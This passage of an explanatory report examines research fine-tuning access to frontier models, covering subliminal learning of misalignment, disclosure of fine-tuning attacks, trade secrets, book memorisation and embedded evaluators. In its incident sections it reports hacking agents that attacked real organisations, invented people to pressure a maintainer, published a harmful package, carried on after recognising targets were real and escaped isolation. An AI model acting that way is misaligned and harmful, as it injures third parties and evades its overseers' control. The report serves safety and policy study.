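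Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Misalignment can also be passed on this way. Egler and colleagues made one of their hostile models by training it on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model, and it was one of the models their auditor struggled to detect from the training data alone.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Suppose both begin at θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by:

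$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{student}} \cdot \delta \approx \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and normally moves it closer, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore also pulls the student towards the teacher's animal preferences. A student with a different starting point from the teacher has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits likewise didn't pass between models with different starting points.

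Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the condition isn't strict. They trained many pairs of small open-weight models to see which shared features matter, and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
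|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually much weaker. Exceptions include a 61-point rise in one pair with different starting weights and data order. The Pythia models in most of these tests have only 160 million weights, and a fondness for bears is a simpler trait than a tendency to sabotage, so the table is a poor guide to how far misalignment would spread between frontier models.

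The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues got a student based on the open-weight model Qwen to name wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9%. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the share fell to 12.9%. They saw no transfer when they trained every weight instead of a small adapter, and concluded that adapters cause the effect. That conclusion goes too far, because Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model. Even if the effect were limited to adapters, providers would still face the risk, because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use them.

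A research model can pass on its traits only if somebody trains another model on its outputs. The developer is the most likely to do this by accident, since its next models may share a starting point with the research model and it may train on text from its own servers. It can prevent this by marking the project's traffic and keeping it out of training data. The traits could also spread through publication. If the team posts a large file of its model's answers online, a customer who later tunes the same original model on that file would create the conditions for this. The team can publish scores and a few sample answers instead, or label the file clearly. Filtering the answers for bad content isn't enough, as the number lists show.

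### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, developers and testers disclosed that models with lowered safeguards had taken harmful actions on the open internet during tests by two outside organisations. Neither organisation had fine-tuned the models, but the incidents are the best evidence of what can happen when someone other than the developer runs a powerful model without its usual protections.

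The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set seven models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and ran it 122 times, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking, and had given the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

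In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

All of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, while Mythos 5's came from nine of its 43, or about one in five. These rates aren't independent, because one agent left public messages and login details for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

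AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its first security alert, on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general network security, because AISI was not monitoring the agents in real time.

The other organisation was Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Its simulations were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Some models attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that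 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems through Irregular's environment. These six runs made up three incidents. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems before it was removed about an hour later.

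Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search, but the earliest incident that search found dated from April. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. A later, larger search found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

OpenAI (2026) responded on 4 August by announcing a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how it identifies risky tests, when it grants internet access or lowers safeguards, and what it requires for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests and for reporting incidents. OpenAI also promised to bring together government institutes, testers and other developers to improve shared practice. It wrote that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing, and it did not mention fine-tuning.

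### What the incidents mean for altered models

Anthropic's models at Irregular still had their safety training and lacked only the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. If such models can do this, there is little reason to expect more restraint from one that a researcher has deliberately misaligned. In one of the three incidents, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself, which a misaligned model might not do.

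The incidents also show how hard it is to monitor an agent whose job is to carry out attacks. Irregular explains that ordinary security software flags most of what such an agent legitimately does, which makes a forbidden action hard to spot among the permitted ones. A university group running its first altered agent would probably do worse than AISI and Irregular, which test dangerous models professionally.

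The incidents can't show that fine-tuning makes such behaviour more likely, because nobody had tuned the models for the tests. If a developer cites them, the obvious reply is that the harm came from internet access and loose isolation, which are separate from training and have their own remedies. Anthropic largely takes this view of its own cases, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly treated this as true.

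The reply is strong for Irregular, where closing one connection would have kept every action inside the simulation. It is a little weaker for AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose. AISI's report lists unclear instructions and near-impossible tasks among the causes, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. At Irregular, too, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Bad isolation made this behaviour possible but doesn't fully explain it.

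Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The incident is a reason to treat isolation as one of several safeguards when a model is very good at hacking, and to doubt that altered models are safe merely because the developer's own staff run them.

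For most models and most projects, though, better isolation seems achievable fairly quickly. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends much the same order of work. Its ten voluntary practices include verifying containment before restarting an agent. They are mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so they would suit a laboratory running an altered agent but would hardly apply to a researcher who asks an altered chatbot 48 questions.

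Researchers can study harmful actions without a real network. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire outside world, including websites and people, so nothing the agent did could reach anyone. GPT-6 Astra invented false identities, deceived simulated developers, and carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation, so the rates may be different on real systems. But a team could start with a simulation to test whether training on insecure code also makes an agent sabotage its users, and a developer could approve that experiment without giving the team live internet access.

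## Publications that could help attackers

Nobody can recall a published paper, even if the developer deletes the tuned model when the project ends. If a fine-tuning study describes a way to weaken safeguards, any reader can try it on other models, even years later and without the developer's knowledge. Researchers may also publish their training data and code, and a ready-made dataset helps an unskilled attacker far more than a description of one.

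Some researchers have been careless about publishing material that could help attackers. Henderson and colleagues found that people who had broken models' safeguards had published detailed instructions for cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. Henderson's group asked governments to consider issuing guidelines for releasing such material, and to push for legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly. In a discussion summarised by the UK AISI, professional evaluators said that what to share and what to withhold was an open question.

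### Shevlane and Dafoe's test

Publication also helps the people who protect models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 models in 2019, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake text, and critics objected with arguments from computer security.

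Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have found it anyway. Those who gain most are therefore people who can apply a published method but couldn't have invented it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, a fix exists, and the fix reaches everyone who needs it.

A vendor can often write a patch for an ordinary software flaw within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

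Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. If every team reasons like that, everything gets published. They want each team to ask what decision it would like the whole field to make.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits human habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason applies only weakly to attacks on a fine-tuning service, which is software on one company's servers. The paper also weighs only the effects on security, so research that does net harm to security may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

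### Three kinds of finding

An attacker with an account might well find a flaw in one provider's service without help. The provider can protect all its customers at once by changing its own servers, but until it does, details of the flaw mostly help attackers. The sensible course is to tell the provider privately, allow time for a fix and then publish.

This works only if the provider can fix the flaw. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) describes an attack that exposes a limit of defences that judge each piece of data separately. The researchers argued that publishing it wouldn't raise the risk in the short term, because other attacks are more practical, and that people should stop relying on defences with known limits. The first argument holds only while those other attacks still work, since this one may be the best option left once providers block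 them.

Publishing a general method for attacking open-weight models helps defenders less, since a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But attackers usually gain little from it. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), a study of how two common fine-tuning attacks work, argues that its disclosures create no fundamentally new risk because many models are already available in versions without safety training. This is a better argument than pointing to earlier papers, because it concerns what attackers already have.

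When developers have kept dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its original training data, even the version without safety training lacks that knowledge. A team that discovered a cheap way to give such a model dangerous knowledge of biology would have a strong reason to withhold the method.

Findings about how misalignment arises usually favour defenders. Someone who wants a malicious model can train it on malicious examples, so they gain little from learning that insecure code can have a similar effect. A company that fine-tunes models for honest purposes learns from the same finding to test them on unrelated questions and to stop training early. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their test, which weighs whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, could also cover accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. In this case, publication helps those users by warning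 them of the risk.

Some findings also show how to get past a provider's checks. For example, the discovery that lists of numbers can pass misalignment from one model to another can help someone hide harmful training from a data scan. A team can publish the effect without releasing the working files.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe several kinds of partial release, from the basic insight alone to code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Qi and colleagues, for example, planned to release their code without all the harmful data. Leaving out the code mainly hinders less skilled attackers, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Partial release mostly delays misuse, because other people often build the missing tools later.

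### From private notice to publication

Researchers have used private notice for several weaknesses in fine-tuning services, with mixed results.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to hide harmful training from a provider. The researchers had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, and they gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before releasing their results. They don't report a fix. They considered the attack impossible to launch at the time because OpenAI offered GPT-4 fine-tuning only to trusted commercial partners, but OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning about two months later.

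*Fun-tuning* (2025) showed how Google's tuning service could help attackers. The researchers used the loss-like numbers it returned to search for text that would make ordinary Gemini models follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and they succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a standard test. They told Google on 18 November 2024, and the paper appeared in January 2025. In late March, according to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025), Google said it was always working on defences, while the researchers thought a fix might remove features useful to developers. Google limited the service's parameters in early April, about four and a half months after the researchers first told it about the attack.

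Such limits can also hinder safety research. Schreiber and Goldstein's test on GPT-4o, for example, depended on a very low learning rate. A provider could exempt approved projects from the limits.

The Gemini API stopped supporting fine-tuning in May 2025, though it stayed available on Google's cloud platform. A reply in *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says Google had retired the last model that supported it. The timing alone doesn't show that the attack contributed to the change.

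In a third case, *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that training on harmless-looking data could undo safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, filed a formal security report six days later and received a bounty on 21 February. Both companies confirmed that they understood the weakness and allowed publication, but neither announced a fix. The paper includes simple defences that stop most earlier attacks of this type, but its new attack is harder to prevent. The researchers published partly to warn other providers, who would otherwise have had no reason to look for the weakness.

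A detailed report can change how providers respond to a flaw, as a recent disclosure outside fine-tuning shows. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) builds on a flaw that a researcher named Green disclosed in May 2026. By Green's account, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. The later team sent them full technical details and early results from scans of public datasets, where it had found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attacks.

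OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a model. Providers can fix some weaknesses once they accept that these exist, but a notice period before publication doesn't guarantee a fix.

These cases also weaken the argument for refusing research access because of what researchers might publish. *Fun-tuning* required only a service that Google offered to developers generally. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* came from a team that had special access and worked closely with OpenAI throughout. A developer has more influence over what researchers publish when those researchers work under an agreement than when they find a flaw as ordinary customers.

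### Publication terms on offer

The developers' terms for outside evaluators are the closest guide to what a fine-tuning researcher might get. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) with answers and documents the institute collected a year later.

| Developer | Terms in July 2025 | Terms in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free publication of tests on a released model; approval needed for results from before release | The same; some findings stay internal because the evaluator prefers it |
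| Anthropic | No answer in the survey | Publication after company review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind | No answer in the survey | Google publishes its own high-level summary and has the final say on its content |
| Meta | No answer in the survey | Not specified |
| Z.ai | Free publication, publication after review, and a promise to reprint an independent report uncut | No outside testing before release |

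Z.ai's 2025 answer looks the most generous, but the company wrote that it intended to share its model with evaluators it wouldn't name, so nobody could check whether it did. Among the large American developers, OpenAI has the least restrictive terms for released models.

Researchers would probably be much less free to publish the results of a fine-tuning project. OpenAI's published sample contract terms treat as confidential the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that the public can't use by the proposed publication date. The outputs of a new GPT model stop being confidential when OpenAI launches it. A researcher's privately tuned version would never launch, so its outputs would remain confidential and the team would need written approval to publish them. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. Applicants should ask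 for an explicit exception for the models they tune.

Researchers who report a flaw through a bounty programme can also lose the right to publish it. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's private programme lets participants reveal only that it exists and that they take part. Google leaves the timing of disclosure to the researcher but expects advance notice. OpenAI allowed *No, of Course I Can!* to be published, so a bounty doesn't always prevent publication, but researchers should read the terms before they submit anything.

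### When review hides unwelcome results

A company that can remove dangerous instructions from a paper could use the same power to remove embarrassing results. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies may cite "infohazard" concerns (that the information itself is dangerous) to limit transparency. It gives no example of a company doing so.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, has repeatedly published under such terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It made the same disclosure about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Lawyers can judge whether a text breaks a confidentiality agreement, but communications staff look after the company's reputation, so their role in approving a safety evaluation invites suspicion even if they never misuse it.

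METR's disclosures about the cuts are fairly reassuring. Sato, one of its researchers, listed the cuts from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that they didn't affect the conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. Still, outsiders see only the reports that OpenAI approved, so they can't tell from those whether it ever blocked one.

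A team can often publish an unwelcome result without the details that would help an attacker. AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) repeats this result and outlines how the testers strengthened the attack, but leaves out the pattern. Readers learn that the safeguards failed and roughly how much skill was needed to break them, which is what they need to judge the product.

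In the same post, OpenAI wants evaluation reports to cover the claim, the system tested, the budget, the methods and the validity checks, subject to security or confidentiality concerns. In a fine-tuning study, that exception could cover almost everything, because the method is often the dangerous part. The agreement should therefore list in advance what a reviewer may remove, such as working datasets, exact training settings and trigger phrases. It should not let the reviewer remove the scores, the model's name or the conclusions.

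Security staff should make the cuts and give a written reason for each. A deadline matters as much as the list, because a company can block a paper by not answering. Thirty days seems enough to read a draft. If the paper describes a flaw the company can fix, the notice period could be 90 days. After that, the team may publish an account that leaves out how to exploit the flaw, whether or not the company has acted.

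When the two sides disagree about a cut, someone independent of both should read the full text. Illinois's SB 315 uses a similar arrangement for audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer can't tie payment to the outcome. The developer must post a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. A research agreement could name a government institute or a retired security expert for this role. The published paper should also state where the cuts are and whether they affect the conclusions, as METR's researchers have done.

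Some results are hard to publish without helping attackers. If a team finds that one filter fails completely on one subject, naming both tells attackers where to look. The team can first report the failure to the developer and the independent reader, then publish the specifics once the developer has fixed it. If the developer hasn't fixed it by the deadline, the team can still disclose that a safeguard failed, how often, and how long the developer has known.

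## Exposure of trade secrets

OpenAI's sample contract protects trade secrets for longer than other confidential information, so it matters what counts as one. The legal definition is narrower than everyday usage, which often covers anything a company would rather not share.

Under the United States' Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets applies much the same test. Owners don't have to register a secret, and protection can last indefinitely, but it ends once the information becomes generally known.

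A company can show a secret to a supplier or researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement and still meet the reasonable-measures requirement, which preserves its legal claim. It may lose that claim if it shows the secret to someone who hasn't agreed to keep it confidential. A developer therefore has good legal reasons to require a contract, restricted accounts and a record of who saw what, but not to refuse access to every outsider.

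Reverse engineering is the main gap in this protection. Under the American act, someone who works out a secret by studying a product they obtained fairly has not used improper means. The European directive also allows reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. A developer can ban it in the research agreement, and the ban is easier to enforce against named people at a university than against an anonymous customer.

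Trade secrets also lose value over time. A rival might have paid to learn the internal dimensions of GPT-4o in 2024, but would be unlikely to now. When a developer cites trade secrets to protect an old model, an applicant can ask which facts about it are still worth money.

### What an interface reveals and what it doesn't

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne went through the things a developer may want to hide from outside evaluators in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Design and training methods have the clearest commercial value. By an estimate they cite, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the share of computing power still needed after a year is:

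$$2^{-12/8} \approx 0.35$$

If a rival a year behind learned every improvement at once, it could match the leader with about 35% of the computing power it would otherwise need. OpenAI left the design of GPT-4 out of its technical report with this kind of competition in mind.

A fine-tuning interface exposes very little of this, as the table shows.

| Information | What a fine-tuning interface can reveal | What takes documents or talks with staff |
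|---|---|---|
| Size and design | The model's width, if the service returns output scores or lets users download adapters | The number and type of layers, and most other design choices |
| Training methods | How easily further training changes the model | The order of the stages, the reward functions and the engineering tricks |
| Safety filters | Which requests and answers they block, and any reason they return | The code, the thresholds and the developer's own list of weaknesses |
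| Training data | Passages the model has memorised | The full list of sources, their proportions and how the developer got them |

Training methods are the least exposed of the four kinds of trade secret. A team that compares a model without refusal training to the commercial version can measure what the safety training changed, but can't tell whether the developer used ten thousand examples or a million, or who wrote them.

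Filters are more exposed, because anyone who sends enough requests can work out what they block. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safeguards can be valuable intellectual property, since strong safeguards make a model easier to sell. But ordinary customers can also probe a public model's filters, so a research account adds little risk unless it returns more detail about why a filter blocked something.

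Fine-tuning increases the exposure of training data more than that of other trade secrets, because developers disclose little about the data but some of it remains in the weights. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that rates developers' openness, gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. OpenAI had named only broad categories, such as public internet text and material from partners.

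### Bringing out memorised books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model recite copyrighted books. They cut purchased books into passages of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each, and trained models to turn the summaries back into the original text. A company building a writing assistant for novelists might want much the same training. They then tested the models on summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, collecting 100 answers for each passage.

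The test covered 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. Liu and colleagues tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker. They scored each book by coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book inside a matching run of at least 5 words}}{\text{all words in the book}}$$

A run counts if it appears in any of the answers, and phrases already present in the summary don't count.

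| Model | Fine-tuning data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 7.4% |
| All three models | Other books by the author tested | 35.2% |
| All three models | Haruki Murakami's novels, tested on 32 other authors | 48.5% |

*Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales*, an issue of The Batch newsletter, summarises an experiment in which GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the longest runs exceeded 460 words. With training on Murakami alone, coverage passed 40% for 36 of 51 books by other authors.

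The averages make the copying sound worse than it is. In the Murakami test, about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and with 100 attempts per passage, some of those will be ordinary phrases. Control tests showed that chance would produce far less overlap, so most of the effect is real. Only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of more than 50 words, or roughly 3% of an average book. But results varied widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in such long runs, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Popular books had the most text reproduced, and their publishers are best able to sue.

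Two further tests indicate that the text came from the models' original training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, which were almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Machine-written stories, which were not in that data, had little effect. Liu and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta published versions from before and after its training as an assistant. The early version reached 92.0% coverage. The finished assistant scored 10.5% to 24.5% on the books they tried, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. So training the model as an assistant had mostly hidden the books without removing them.

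A provider's scan of the training file would not catch this, because Virginia Woolf's novels contain nothing that a filter for violence or illicit advice should block.

### Why this worries lawyers more than rivals

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar statement. Long verbatim passages in a model's output are evidence against those statements. In two US cases decided in 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training on books was fair use, meaning a use that needs no permission. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that a key factor in both cases was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books. If users can easily extract long passages, the fair use defence is weaker, because the output could replace the book.

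Liu and colleagues reason that claimants who can prove that a model's weights contain copies of its training data may also be able to sue in any country where the developer makes the model available, under that country's law, even if all the training took place in the United States. In a 2025 case between Getty Images and Stability AI, the High Court in London found no infringement partly because the image model did not store its training data.

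Courts may be less persuaded than this suggests. Few readers would fine-tune a model and sample it a hundred times per passage instead of buying a novel, and a judge might blame anyone who did. The evidence about where the books came from is also circumstantial. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in collections of pirated books. In two large collections of web text, 90% of the longest recited passages had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored punctuation and capitalization.

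Rivals would learn much less, because the three models had memorised the same books to a similar degree, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two models. A competitor that extracted *Twilight* from GPT-4o would mostly learn that OpenAI had used a book the competitor had also used. Legal exposure is therefore the more believable motive for hiding this kind of data, and Bucknall and colleagues also list protection from copyright claims among developers' reasons for secrecy. A developer may sincerely fear such claims, but it shouldn't present that fear as concern about competitors. Authors have a fair claim to evidence that a company copied their books.

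Restricting researchers wouldn't have prevented this experiment, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both open to paying customers. For a new model with no public tuning service, research access could be the only way to run it, but the developer can then leave its copyright filter on. Liu and colleagues got lower scores on some books from Gemini because Google's filter returned empty answers. The filter's output also showed the book's title and the position of the matching passage. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books on its servers, though a list of digital fingerprints might do the same job. They doubt that better filters can fully solve the problem. Only teams studying memorisation need the filter off, so leaving it on wouldn't hinder research on hidden triggers.

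### Researchers have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that discussions of access have neglected the evaluator's side. They describe what the model's owner *M* and the evaluator *E* each want to keep private, *P*, and what each needs from the other, *R*. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these hold:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

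The evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to hide, such as details of the training data. The owner may want to watch evaluators to check that they stay within agreed limits and keep good security, but this reveals their test questions, which they want to hide.

Test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. Some tests, such as those for hacking, contain material that would be dangerous if it leaked. Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the conditions of the official American emissions test and ran cleaner during it. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and keeps control of the model throughout.

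The problem is worse with fine-tuning than with ordinary testing. To plant a hidden trigger in a model, a team has to upload examples that contain the trigger. If the team wants to test whether the developer's own auditors can detect it, the developer will have the trigger before the test starts. The team would have to trust the company to keep the file away from the auditors.

Some people think evaluators should hide nothing from the developer. After one early audit of an Anthropic model, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that the developer could instead give evaluators more information and access, and that independence may justify some duplicated effort.

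They consider three ways to protect both sides.

A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass on only what the developer and the researchers each need. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to find an intermediary they trust.

Cryptography could replace some of that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in March 2025 protected only the developer, who could still see the whole audit. The researchers knew of no work that could guarantee evaluators that the company running an interface wasn't logging their requests. Such a guarantee is hard to give because a proof that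 a computer did a calculation correctly doesn't show that nobody copied the input.

Secure enclaves come closest to serving both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner look inside. In an early demonstration, an enclave held the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights, and neither side could read the other's secret. But the demonstration could run only benchmark tests, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture. It doesn't establish that enclaves can handle fine-tuning a frontier model, a much bigger job that would involve training across many chips and then storing and querying the tuned model.

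For now, a fine-tuning team has to rely mostly on a contract. The contract can forbid the developer to train on the team's files and limit which employees may open them. It can also require the developer to give each model version an arbitrary identifier, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as an early step. The team could then tell whether the developer had swapped the model, without learning how the model works.

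### OpenAI lets assessors in

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model can do damage long before its release. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the break-in, and that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

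OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access described |
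|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, flagged behaviour, some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts |
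| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal activity |

Other companies had shared such material before OpenAI did. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could then disclose only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

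The new pilots have detailed rules about secrets. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the deal.

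Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December and takes no payment from the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that OpenAI can approve or reject Transluce's staff, decides on every request for further access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

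In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same point about the whole programme, objecting that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

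Apollo and OpenAI were at odds over the arrangement within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to have six people there for four months to examine training, testing and internal use. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended, and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision during talks. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*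 (EconoTimes, 2026).

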